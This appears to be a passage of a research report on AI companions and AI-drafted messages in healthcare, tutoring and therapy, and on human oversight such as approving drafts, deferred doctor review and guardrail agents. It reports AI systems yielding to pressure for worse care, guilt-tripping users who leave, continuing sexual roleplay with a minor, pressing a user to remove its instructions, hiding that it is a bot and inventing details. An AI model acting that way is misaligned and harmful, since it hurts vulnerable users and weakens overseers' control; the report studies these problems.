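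Adding an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first helped somewhat. In paediatric cases that combined pressure with a caregiver persona, it reduced the failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining failure rates are a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

### When teenagers find it hard to leave

Companions also fail to let people leave. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used an AI model to pick out those that teenagers had probably written. They then analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

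Some users described benefits. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot before confessing feelings to a crush, and another found it easier to describe panic through a fictional scene than directly. Others were giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. One user's companion acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of guilt.

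Users also reported chatbots that ignored clear limits. In one roleplay, a chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted contact after the user said they were underage. The study can't show how common any of this is, because people choose what to post and the researchers could only infer their ages.

To address these problems, Namvarpour and colleagues apply four design principles from earlier work, known together as CARE:

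- **Comprehensive Needs:** adapt to what each user needs, without assuming that everyone wants the same kind of comfort.
- **Attachment-awareness:** recognise that attention and memory strengthen attachment, and don't use them to create dependence.
- **Respectful Empathy:** be warm, but honest about being an AI, and respect the user's judgement and boundaries.
- **Ease of Exit:** let users pause, delete memories or leave, without any show of jealousy or distress.

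The researchers propose enforcing these principles with software that surrounds the model, manages its memory, persona and tools, and checks its replies. They have not yet tested whether this works. CARE gives most of the control to the user, which suits an adult better than a 13-year-old. A teenager who can delete a companion's memories may delete information a parent or therapist would need.

### Companions that make contact first

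Some companions can wake on a timer, make notes while the user is away and send the first message. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects with such features, including four companions and four assistants. They did not run the systems.

Companions could contact the user for the sake of the relationship, while the assistants needed a practical reason, such as a reminder. Miru, a companion app, may send a casual greeting when the user has been quiet for a long time or has not replied to its last message. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat runs the model after a period of silence and sends the model's output to the user's phone, unless the model produces a specific marker for staying quiet.

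The systems also differ in what happens when a user says no. N.E.K.O., another companion, waits longer before its next invitation if the user declines a game, and its code pauses contact after a goodbye. GAIA, an assistant, has only a written instruction not to repeat declined offers, so a refusal holds only if the model follows the instruction. Miru records the user's response in its notes on the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows the user these notes. A parent reading the conversation could not tell which of these applied.

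Memory raises a similar problem. GAIA counts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, but Miru also stores impressions the model has formed. A companion built this way could record its guess that a girl's father makes her anxious and rely on it in later conversations without anyone confirming it.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. One restricted her companion to read-only file access after it changed files on her computer. Another deleted much of her system instructions after the companion objected that they were too controlling. The group is small and unusual, but the second case suggests a risk in care, where a lonely patient might remove a limit because the companion asked. Someone other than the patient may need to control such settings.

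The researchers recommend limits enforced in code, such as confirmation before each action, read-only access, and refusals stored as fixed rules. They also recommend that companions stay silent by default and send a message only when the model decides to.

### Why companies might weaken the limits

Many of these limits reduce the time users spend on a company's product. A break reminder can end a session, and so can a suggestion to call a friend. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives and training for engagement among the possible causes of harmful behaviour, and notes that the developers of the popular companion XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper proposes causes for others to test, so it doesn't show how much engagement targets contribute.

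A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains little from an extra hour of conversation, but it still has an incentive to make users feel unable to cancel. One user in the Reddit study kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

OpenAI replies that it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Its break reminders and rules against emotional dependence are consistent with this. Critics can hold the company to this commitment, but OpenAI judges which time is beneficial, and outsiders would need its usage data to check. OpenAI also expects competition to discourage developers from imposing overly restrictive rules on users, but the same competition could draw users away from a companion that encourages them to log off. This pressure is probably greatest on companies that sell only companionship, because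 a user who needs the companion less has little other reason to keep paying.

### Does referral leave people without help?

A companion that answers every difficult question with "talk to a professional" may be useless to someone who faces a long wait to see one. Teenagers in the Reddit posts said they turned to chatbots because other help would have required permission or an appointment. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health until age restrictions cut off their access. These accounts show why a referral alone can feel like a refusal, though they don't show that the chatbots improved anyone's health.

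The objection holds for a companion that only refers patients elsewhere, but a companion can do more while keeping within its role. While a patient waits for an appointment, it can explain what is known about a condition, teach a breathing exercise, look for cheaper services and help the patient prepare. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that has to decline part of a request should similarly look for other ways to help. For example, if a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should refuse but offer to help appeal the decision or find a patient advocate.

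Help of this kind matters most when the recommended care is hard to manage, which is also when the models in the caregiver study gave in most often. If a daughter cannot drive her father to rehabilitation three times a week, the companion does little for her by repeating the recommendation, and it may harm her father by agreeing that he can do without rehabilitation. It could help her look for transport or home visits, and draft a question to his doctor about what to do if neither is available.

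Many conversations need no referral. When a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight, OpenAI recommends simply offering to talk about it or about something else.

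## Having an adult approve each message before it is sent

Instructions alone do not reliably keep an AI companion in its role, so some services put an adult between the AI and the child or patient. In one design, the AI suggests what to say and the adult does the talking. In the other, the AI drafts each message and the adult checks and approves it before it is sent. Most of the evidence comes from maths tutoring, where messages are short and an expert can spot a mistake quickly. Checking is harder for therapists, because a reply to a distressed patient can do harm even if it is factually correct.

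### Suggestions for a tutor who does the talking

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool for people who tutor children by text chat. It suggests three replies, and the tutor can choose one, edit it or ask for new ones. Stanford University researchers tested it in spring 2024 in a randomised trial with about 1,000 primary school pupils, described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master their topic than pupils whose tutors worked alone. The gain was up to 9 points for pupils whose tutors had low ratings or little experience.

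The researchers think Tutor CoPilot worked by improving how tutors taught. Tutors with the tool were 10 points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. If that is right, suggestions should help a new teaching assistant more than a veteran teacher, but a new assistant is also less likely to notice a poor suggestion.

This design gives the adult the most control, since she takes part in the conversation and can write in her own words. But a tutor who always sends the first suggestion unchanged is doing much the same as approving a draft, so how much she decides depends on her habits as well as the software.

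### Approving drafts in a maths lesson

The most detailed test of approving messages before they are sent was a seven-week trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching.

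Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform also randomised each of the 74 pupils' chat sessions. In some, the tutor wrote every message herself. In the others, LearnLM drafted the messages and the tutor revised each one until she would have been happy to send it as her own.

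The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unedited. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to delete or replace an emoji. Most of the other edits were also short, and the median edit changed 59 characters.

Tutors edited messages mainly to adjust the pace, which accounted for 44.3% of the changes. LearnLM had instructions to guide pupils with questions and never give the answer, and it often kept asking after a pupil had understood. In one case, a pupil had found the right answer and LearnLM asked why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with a one-line explanation so the pupil could move on. All five tutors the researchers interviewed described pupils becoming frustrated when LearnLM kept asking questions.

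Another 33.6% of the edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question, and 19.5% changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped twice before by saying, "Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!" LearnLM could not do this because it received no information about earlier sessions. The tutors therefore mostly contributed patience and familiarity with the pupils, and rarely had to correct the maths.

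### Five errors, among the drafts that tutors changed

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found five factual errors but no harmful content. In one draft, LearnLM wrote that a pupil had answered "certain" when he had chosen "impossible". Another contained a stray word in Chinese characters. The tutors had corrected all five errors before sending the messages.

The researchers divided the five errors by all 3,617 drafts to get an error rate of 0.1%. But the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it would not have counted a mistake in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. The result is good evidence that tutors noticed few errors in LearnLM's drafts, but it doesn't measure how many they missed.

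LearnLM also had an easier task than a companion has. The platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the likely misconception and a correct explanation, whereas a companion replying to a lonely teenager has no correct explanation to work from. The researchers see their study as limited evidence even for school subjects such as history or literature.

### What the pupils learned

The researchers measured whether pupils corrected their mistake on a second attempt, whether they answered any later question in the unit correctly, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The table gives estimated success rates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies within the interval.

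| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

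Chatting with a tutor clearly helped pupils correct their mistakes more than a hint did, whether or not LearnLM was involved. The most publicised result is LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over tutors alone on the next unit. The credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM did better. That may be slightly too high, because the 74 pupils each contributed many attempts, which the analysis apparently treats as independent.

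The trial could have understated any advantage of using LearnLM, because tutors switched between sessions with and without it on the same day. Three of the five tutors interviewed had learned teaching techniques from its drafts. One began asking pupils why they had chosen an answer, where she used to look for the misconception herself. If she also did this in sessions without LearnLM, the difference between the two kinds of session would shrink.

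Tutors approved every message in this trial and edited a quarter of them, so the trial cannot support Stanford SCALE's conclusion that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". No pupils chatted with an unsupervised LearnLM, so the trial also cannot show how much the tutors' approval improved learning or safety.

### Who the pupil thinks is writing

LearnLM's instructions were to use a human first name and not let pupils know it was a bot. They included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. The chat window looked the same in both kinds of session. Before the trial, the researchers told pupils that their tutors might rely on AI support, and the pupils consented.

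This conflicts with the rule that a companion should tell people it is an AI. The usual defence is that the tutor is speaking, since she reads every message and takes responsibility for it. That is reasonable when she rewrites a quarter of the drafts, but less so if she approves nearly all of them after a glance. If a company later removed the tutor and kept the instructions, the reminder about a real person would be false.

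However, *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people trusted replies less, and rated them lower, when a label attributed them to AI. A therapist might therefore be tempted not to mention that AI drafted her comforting message. Telling patients at the start that she uses AI drafts and approves each one is more honest, and patients generally prefer AI with a human involved to AI alone.

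### The larger follow-up trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in spring 2026, and tutors still had to approve messages in it. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in ten British secondary schools, divided among four conditions:

- practice questions and recorded videos
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the pupil's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with extra information about the pupil
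- a human tutor working alone

In both AI conditions of Eedi Labs' tutoring trial, a human tutor reviews, edits or rejects every message from LearnLM before the pupil sees it. The extra information given to LearnLM includes the pupil's past performance and earlier misconceptions, according to the trial's public registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). With this information, LearnLM might need fewer of the edits that tutors make because they know a pupil better than it does.

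The new design fixes two weaknesses of the first trial. Each pupil stays in one condition throughout, so effects can build up over a term, and the main outcome is a standardised maths test instead of the next question on the platform. But the researchers based the new trial's size on the comparison between the two AI conditions, and even with the 1,200 pupils they originally expected, that comparison would have had only a 58.6% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison between AI and human tutors involves fewer pupils and is even less sensitive.

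Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026. The results cannot show whether the approval step is necessary, because this trial also has no unsupervised AI condition.

### Drafting replies for therapists

In internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, patients work through exercises online and a therapist answers their written messages, often hours or days later. Lamm and colleagues, a Danish team, wanted to know whether AI could draft these answers well enough for a therapist to review, edit and send.

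Researchers wrote five fictitious messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of lasting, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Danish psychologists wrote a reply to each message, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, an AI model that a clinic can run on its own computers to keep patient data private. The model received a shortened version of the treatment programme, and the researchers used its first answer each time. 54 psychologists and doctors, mostly from Denmark and Sweden, rated the ten replies without knowing who or what had written them.

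The AI and human replies received very similar ratings, averaging 4.00 and 3.96 for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI replies scored slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93) and higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08). The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies, so they could often tell the AI's writing from a therapist's.

Their written comments were more critical. Some found the AI replies polished but generic, with too much empathy and too little challenge, and worried that such replies might encourage patients to avoid what they fear. The human replies were messier but often gave more concrete suggestions. Only 30 of the 54 wrote comments, and people with complaints may be more likely to comment. Even so, the criticism matters for approval, because an overly gentle reply may contain no wrong sentence that a therapist could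 easily delete. To improve it, she has to notice that it should have asked the patient to try taking the bus again.

The pilot is limited evidence for approval before sending, because no therapist reviewed a draft and no patient received one. It did not assess safety, such as how the model would respond to a suicidal patient, and each exchange was a single message and reply. Translation may also have affected the comparison, since the psychologists wrote in Danish and the model wrote directly in English. But Llama 3.1 is an old and fairly small model, and current models would probably do better.

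AI drafts could save therapists a lot of time, though the saving may not appear in practice. The psychologists spent a median of 18 minutes on each reply. At that rate, a therapist with 40 patients who each write once a week would spend 12 hours a week replying. If she could review and edit a draft in six minutes, she would spend four hours. But Lamm and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted replies in ordinary medical care in which the time spent per message did not fall. Reading and correcting a draft can take as long as writing a reply, especially for a clinician who already knows what she wants to say.

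The Danish team also worries that therapists who mostly edit drafts could lose the ability to write good replies, and might come to see themselves as auditors of someone else's therapy. They suggest letting therapists instruct the model as well as receive its drafts. For example, a therapist could decide that a patient needs a firm push, then ask for help with the wording. This design would be closer to Tutor CoPilot, and the therapist would make the clinical decision before the model writes a draft. The law on whether therapists may send AI-written messages at all varies by place, and in Illinois it is unclear.

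### How many conversations one adult can approve

A pupil in a maths lesson needs a reply immediately, whereas a therapist can reply the next day. Suppose each pupil needs a message every two minutes, and a tutor takes 20 seconds to review one. She can review six messages in two minutes, so she can serve at most six pupils. In general, the maximum number of pupils is the time between a pupil's messages divided by the time each review takes.

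The limit of six is optimistic because it holds only if messages arrive evenly spaced and the tutor never edits or pauses. If all six pupils write at once, the last one waits two minutes. If a quarter of the drafts need editing, as in the LearnLM trial, and each of those takes a minute, the average review takes 30 seconds and the tutor can serve only four pupils.

After the trial, the LearnLM team informally tested how many sessions a tutor could handle at once. Six tutors did their usual job while six others played pupils and opened a new session every minute, until the tutor pressed a help button or was inactive for more than a minute. Tutors reached an average of 2.3 simultaneous sessions when writing their own messages and 3.5 with LearnLM's drafts, well short of six.

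One reason is that real maths chats move faster than the example. A supervised session involved about eight exchanges in about five minutes, so each pupil needed a message roughly every 38 seconds. With 3.5 sessions open, a tutor had about 11 seconds to read and edit each draft. At 20 seconds each, she could barely have kept up with two pupils. These figures are rough, but tutors at their limit were probably reading quickly.

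Having tutors approve AI drafts would also save only an estimated 14% of the cost of a session. Supervised sessions took 5.1 minutes, compared with 3.9 when the tutor worked alone, but tutors could run more of them at once. The researchers estimated that each tutor would complete about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, which would reduce the cost of a session from £1.00 to £0.86. Nearly all of the £0.86 is the tutor's pay, and the AI model accounts for less than half a penny, so a company could save almost the entire cost by removing the tutors.

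### When the limit is pushed

A company that keeps its tutors still has a reason to give each of them more pupils. In the two-minute example, suppose a tutor has 12 pupils instead of six. Either each pupil waits four minutes for a message, or the tutor spends 10 seconds on each review instead of 20. Pupils who wait four minutes lose interest or close the chat, so the tutor will probably read faster.

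In ten seconds, a reviewer may be able to check a one-line maths hint, but can't look back through the conversation and notice that the pupil has already answered the question twice. Reviewers would therefore probably stop editing for pace and tone first, although these edits were most of what the tutors contributed. Hurried review also increases the risk of automation bias, yet the records would still show that an adult had approved every message.

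A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. The 74.4% in the LearnLM trial probably reflects good drafts, because the tutors had a clear standard to apply and still made 926 changes. The same rate in a service with 12 pupils per tutor could mean that nobody is reading the drafts properly. A school could more easily tell which is happening if the service recorded how long each review took and capped the number of conversations per tutor. The cap should be based on how long careful reading takes, because the informal test measured when tutors could no longer cope, not how well they reviewed before then.

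Saving reviewers time can itself increase their workload. In a survey after the trial, 82.4% of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once. Lamm and colleagues expect the same in therapy, where managers who see therapists finishing faster may assign them more patients. Therapists would then lose the extra time for careful review or for phoning a patient who needs it.

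Software could also reduce the load by holding back only the drafts that look risky. The chatbot Clare R uses a separate AI model to check messages to and from the user, and is designed to flag more than necessary for human review, as Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. If software held back one draft in ten and released the rest, the limit in the example would rise from six pupils to 60. But the adult would no longer approve the other nine drafts, and the child's safety would depend on whether the software flagged the right one.

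### Reading the messages after they are sent

In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, staff read every message but did not hold any back for approval. For four weeks, 106 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder could use the chatbot, while 104 others had no access to it. Users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Part of that improvement may come from users expecting to get better, because participants knew which group they were in and the comparison group was only on a waiting list (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, *The Digital Mirror*, 2026).

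In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's replies. This was unusual, since Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots and found that human oversight was generally limited. But the clinicians almost certainly reviewed the replies after they were sent. According to a press report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, staff contacted participants directly when Therabot had given an inappropriate reply. They would have had no reason to do this if they had blocked the reply before it was sent. The trial's results therefore do not show how well approval before sending works in therapy.

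*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that users sent the chatbot, Therabot, an average of 260 messages each. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. If each message received one reply, Therabot sent about 27,500 replies. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take about 153 hours, which a small team can manage over several weeks.

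To approve messages before they were sent, staff would have had to do the same reading as soon as each participant wrote, including at night. They would have delayed about 2,100 replies for every one they corrected. For most conversations, the corrections would not justify the delay, since a person who is panicking needs an answer within minutes.

The 13 corrections still came after someone had read the wrong reply. Participants reported trusting Therabot about as much as a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), so some may have been ready to act on what it told them.

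## Separating the conversation from the clinical decision

Most of what a patient discusses with an AI system doesn't need a doctor's approval, but a diagnosis or a change of medicine does. Deferred review therefore withholds only the AI's conclusions until a doctor has authorised them. The best-documented example is g-AMIE, a research system that Google tested in 2025. It is a medical interviewer rather than a companion, and it ends the conversation once it has enough information. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes each step of the review and calls the design asynchronous oversight, because the doctor does not have to be present during the conversation.

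### From the interview to the doctor's message

g-AMIE divides the work among three AI agents. The first, the dialogue agent, interviews the patient by text. It starts with a general history covering symptoms, medicines, past illnesses and family. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions that help to tell them apart. In one test case, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain after meals, and g-AMIE asked how often she took omeprazole, a medicine that reduces stomach acid. At the end, the agent summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct any mistakes and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

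The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, with a limit of three attempts to avoid delaying the conversation. The dialogue agent is already instructed not to give advice, but because it is trained to be helpful, it may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient presses for one.

After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard four-part medical record: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message that explains the diagnosis and plan to the patient in plain language. A doctor reads the case, edits the note and message where necessary, and either authorises the message or asks the patient to come back for a consultation.

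### Where information becomes advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individualised medical advice as either a specific diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change. The definition excludes general facts about a disease.

When the woman with stomach pain asked whether it could be cancer, g-AMIE followed the rule and replied, "I can't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time." A human doctor in the same trial broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine, before any reviewer had seen the case, to have blood tests because "it is important to adjust the dose".

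Many replies are harder to classify. g-AMIE told another patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, "but for now, that's fine". The rater did not consider this definite advice, although a patient could easily take it as reassurance that the latest reading was safe. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of the turns.

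In 96% of turns, the model behind the guardrail agent matched the labels of the two students who agreed most often. With about 13 turns per conversation, it would still mislabel at least one turn in roughly four out of ten conversations if errors were independent. Some of those errors would be harmless false alarms, and the dialogue agent's own instructions should already prevent much of the advice.

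### The doctor's review screen

Google's researchers designed the review screen with ten outpatient doctors, who had between 6 and more than 30 years of experience. Each doctor joined an hour-long video call, where a researcher asked how they used patient records to make decisions, then gave them 20 minutes to design their ideal screen. The researcher told them to think of the AI as a junior doctor texting for approval before finishing a visit. All ten wanted a SOAP note, the format they had trained with, and access to the full conversation so they could see how the AI had reached its conclusions. They also wanted to edit any part of the note.

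The finished screen, which Google calls the clinician cockpit, has the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript and a standard message requesting a follow-up consultation. She then chooses whether to send that request or the diagnosis and plan.

In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note, without checking the transcript, could easily have accepted this assessment.

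Seven of the doctors who used the screen in the trial gave interviews afterwards. They liked the format but found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They also wanted more than two options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

### Sixty simulated consultations

The trial used 60 invented cases, only half of which involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same no-advice rule as g-AMIE and write their own notes and draft messages. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing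 who had conducted the interviews, and 19 other doctors rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the no-advice rule | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave individual advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Reviewing doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct (scored by an AI judge) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
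| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE did well, but the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Doctors normally tell patients what they think as they go along, and nobody had trained these doctors to hold it back. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the trial probably underestimates clinicians significantly and does not show that g-AMIE is better than they are. Only one rater judged whether each conversation kept to the rule, which is a weakness given how often the medical students disagreed. The patients were also actors, and the cases had known answers.

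Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation. However, the consultation times come from an earlier study, and doctors usually talk to patients instead of typing, so the saving over an ordinary appointment is unknown. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

The independent doctors judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 50% of g-AMIE's cases. In most of the others, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly. Reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations. But the edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of cases and better in at most 6.7%. In the stomach pain case, the reviewer added safety advice but did not name an acid-reducing drug or ask for a test for *H.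 pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. Reviewers of the human clinicians' notes on the same case approved plans that included these details.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better than the clinicians', so they had more room to get worse, and the reviewers had no training in the task. The raters may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note looks like. Even so, the trial supports deferred review more as a way to keep a doctor responsible for the decision than as a way to improve the diagnosis.

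### Real patients, with a doctor watching

Google has also tried a different version of AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk* (Campbell, 2026).

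AMIE ended each conversation by presenting possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor, so this was not deferred review. If asked, it also suggested next steps that the doctor might want to discuss. It worded these suggestions tentatively, but g-AMIE's rule would still not have allowed them.

The safeguard was a doctor who watched every chat live over a video call, with camera and microphone off. This supervisor had to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

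- the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else
- the conversation caused the patient serious distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

None of the 100 chats had to stop for these reasons. Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when a supervisor added something: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation had not yet happened. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

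No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, and the clinic had screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone booked for a mental health problem. Even then, two people had to leave the study mid-conversation because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or their mental health instead of the complaint they had booked for. A companion's users often change the subject like this.

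AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, but put it first for only 55. The other 43 went to their appointments having read a list with a different diagnosis at the top. In 16 of 60 survey responses, the doctor reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary. Of the 44 who could have read it, 33 found it helpful for preparing, and 57% thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did in the appointment.

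The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these changes were for the better or whether AMIE improved care. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. Live supervision also takes up a doctor's time for the whole conversation, which deferred review avoids. Better evidence may come from a nationwide randomised study with the virtual care provider Included Health, which Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. That study was still under way in August, according to Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

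### What a companion could borrow

A companion could prepare a question for a clinician in much the same way. The mother of the nine-year-old who sleeps badly could describe bedtimes, snoring and tablet use over several evenings. The companion would check its summary with her, then send the doctor a short note and a draft reply. The doctor could review the case between appointments instead of approving each message under time pressure.

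However, g-AMIE's no-advice rule is too strict for a companion. It treats a tailored referral as medical advice, so a companion could not tell the man who wants to stop his antidepressant to phone his doctor's practice in the morning, which is some of the best help it can give. It would also have to answer every worried question the way g-AMIE answered the one about cancer. A patient may accept that kind of answer in a single interview if a doctor's message will follow, but someone who gets it every night will probably ask another chatbot. A better rule for companions would reserve diagnoses, doses and changes to a treatment plan for review, but always let the companion explain general facts and suggest contacting the clinician.

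Deferred review would fit Vermont's therapy law better than Illinois's, because Vermont requires a professional's review and approval, while Illinois bars AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients.

### Influence before the review

A medical interview is reviewed after it ends, but a companion's conversation can continue for months, so its developers have to decide when a clinician should hear about it. A weekly note is predictable, but the patient may act before it arrives. A note sent whenever a decision comes up is faster, but depends on the AI recognising that the patient is making one. A clinician with many patients could not read every message and would have to rely on summaries, which can leave out an important symptom.

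The harder problem is that comfort and encouragement can settle a decision before anyone reviews it. Suppose the man on the antidepressant tells his companion every evening that he feels flat. It replies that he deserves to feel like himself again and that he is much stronger than he was in the spring. Neither statement is a diagnosis or a recommendation, so a guardrail based on Google's definition would probably let both through. Five weeks later, his doctor advises him to stay on the medicine, but by then he may have decided to stop taking it, or already stopped. The doctor still has the authority to recommend a treatment, but the companion has had much more time to influence what the patient wants.

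The clinic study gives some reason to take this seriously. In interviews, patients described AMIE as empathetic and said it made them feel understood and validated. Supervisors warned that it might validate health anxiety too much, and that patients and clinicians might rely on it too heavily. These reactions followed a single conversation, whereas a companion talks with the same person many times. Neither Google study measured whether the conversation changed which treatment patients wanted, so the size of the effect is unknown.

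The conversation can also influence the reviewer, because the AI writes the note that the doctor reads. In the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, AI models often gave in when a caregiver kept asking for worse care. If a daughter has spent a week arguing that her father doesn't need rehabilitation, the AI's draft plan may already leave it out, and the doctor may not realise that the idea came from her.

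Developers could reduce both kinds of influence by having the note include what the companion has told the user about the decision and who asked for what. The doctor could then use her own message to correct a misleading reply, much as the Boston supervisors corrected AMIE's errors with patients directly after the chat. The companion could also stop encouraging either choice once a question is waiting for review. It could tell the man that his question is on the list for his doctor, and ask what worries him most about staying on the tablets until she reviews it.

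A shorter wait for a doctor's review would help too. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan, whose doctors must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The deadline leaves less time for a bad reply to take effect, but someone has to be on duty whenever patients are writing.

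## Companions that follow a therapist's or teacher's plan

A therapist cannot be on duty whenever her patients write, but she can set goals and permitted exercises in advance for a companion that talks with them without her present. She then monitors the conversations through a summary, the full record or a flag about a problem, and changes the plan if necessary.

### What the therapist controls during the week

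A therapist might assign an anxious patient a two-stop bus ride on Tuesday as practice, and ask him to write down what he expects to go wrong, then what happened. She may also be able to instruct the companion not to help him postpone the ride. But she doesn't control the underlying model, which the vendor may update during the treatment, and models don't always follow such instructions when a user repeatedly asks for something else.

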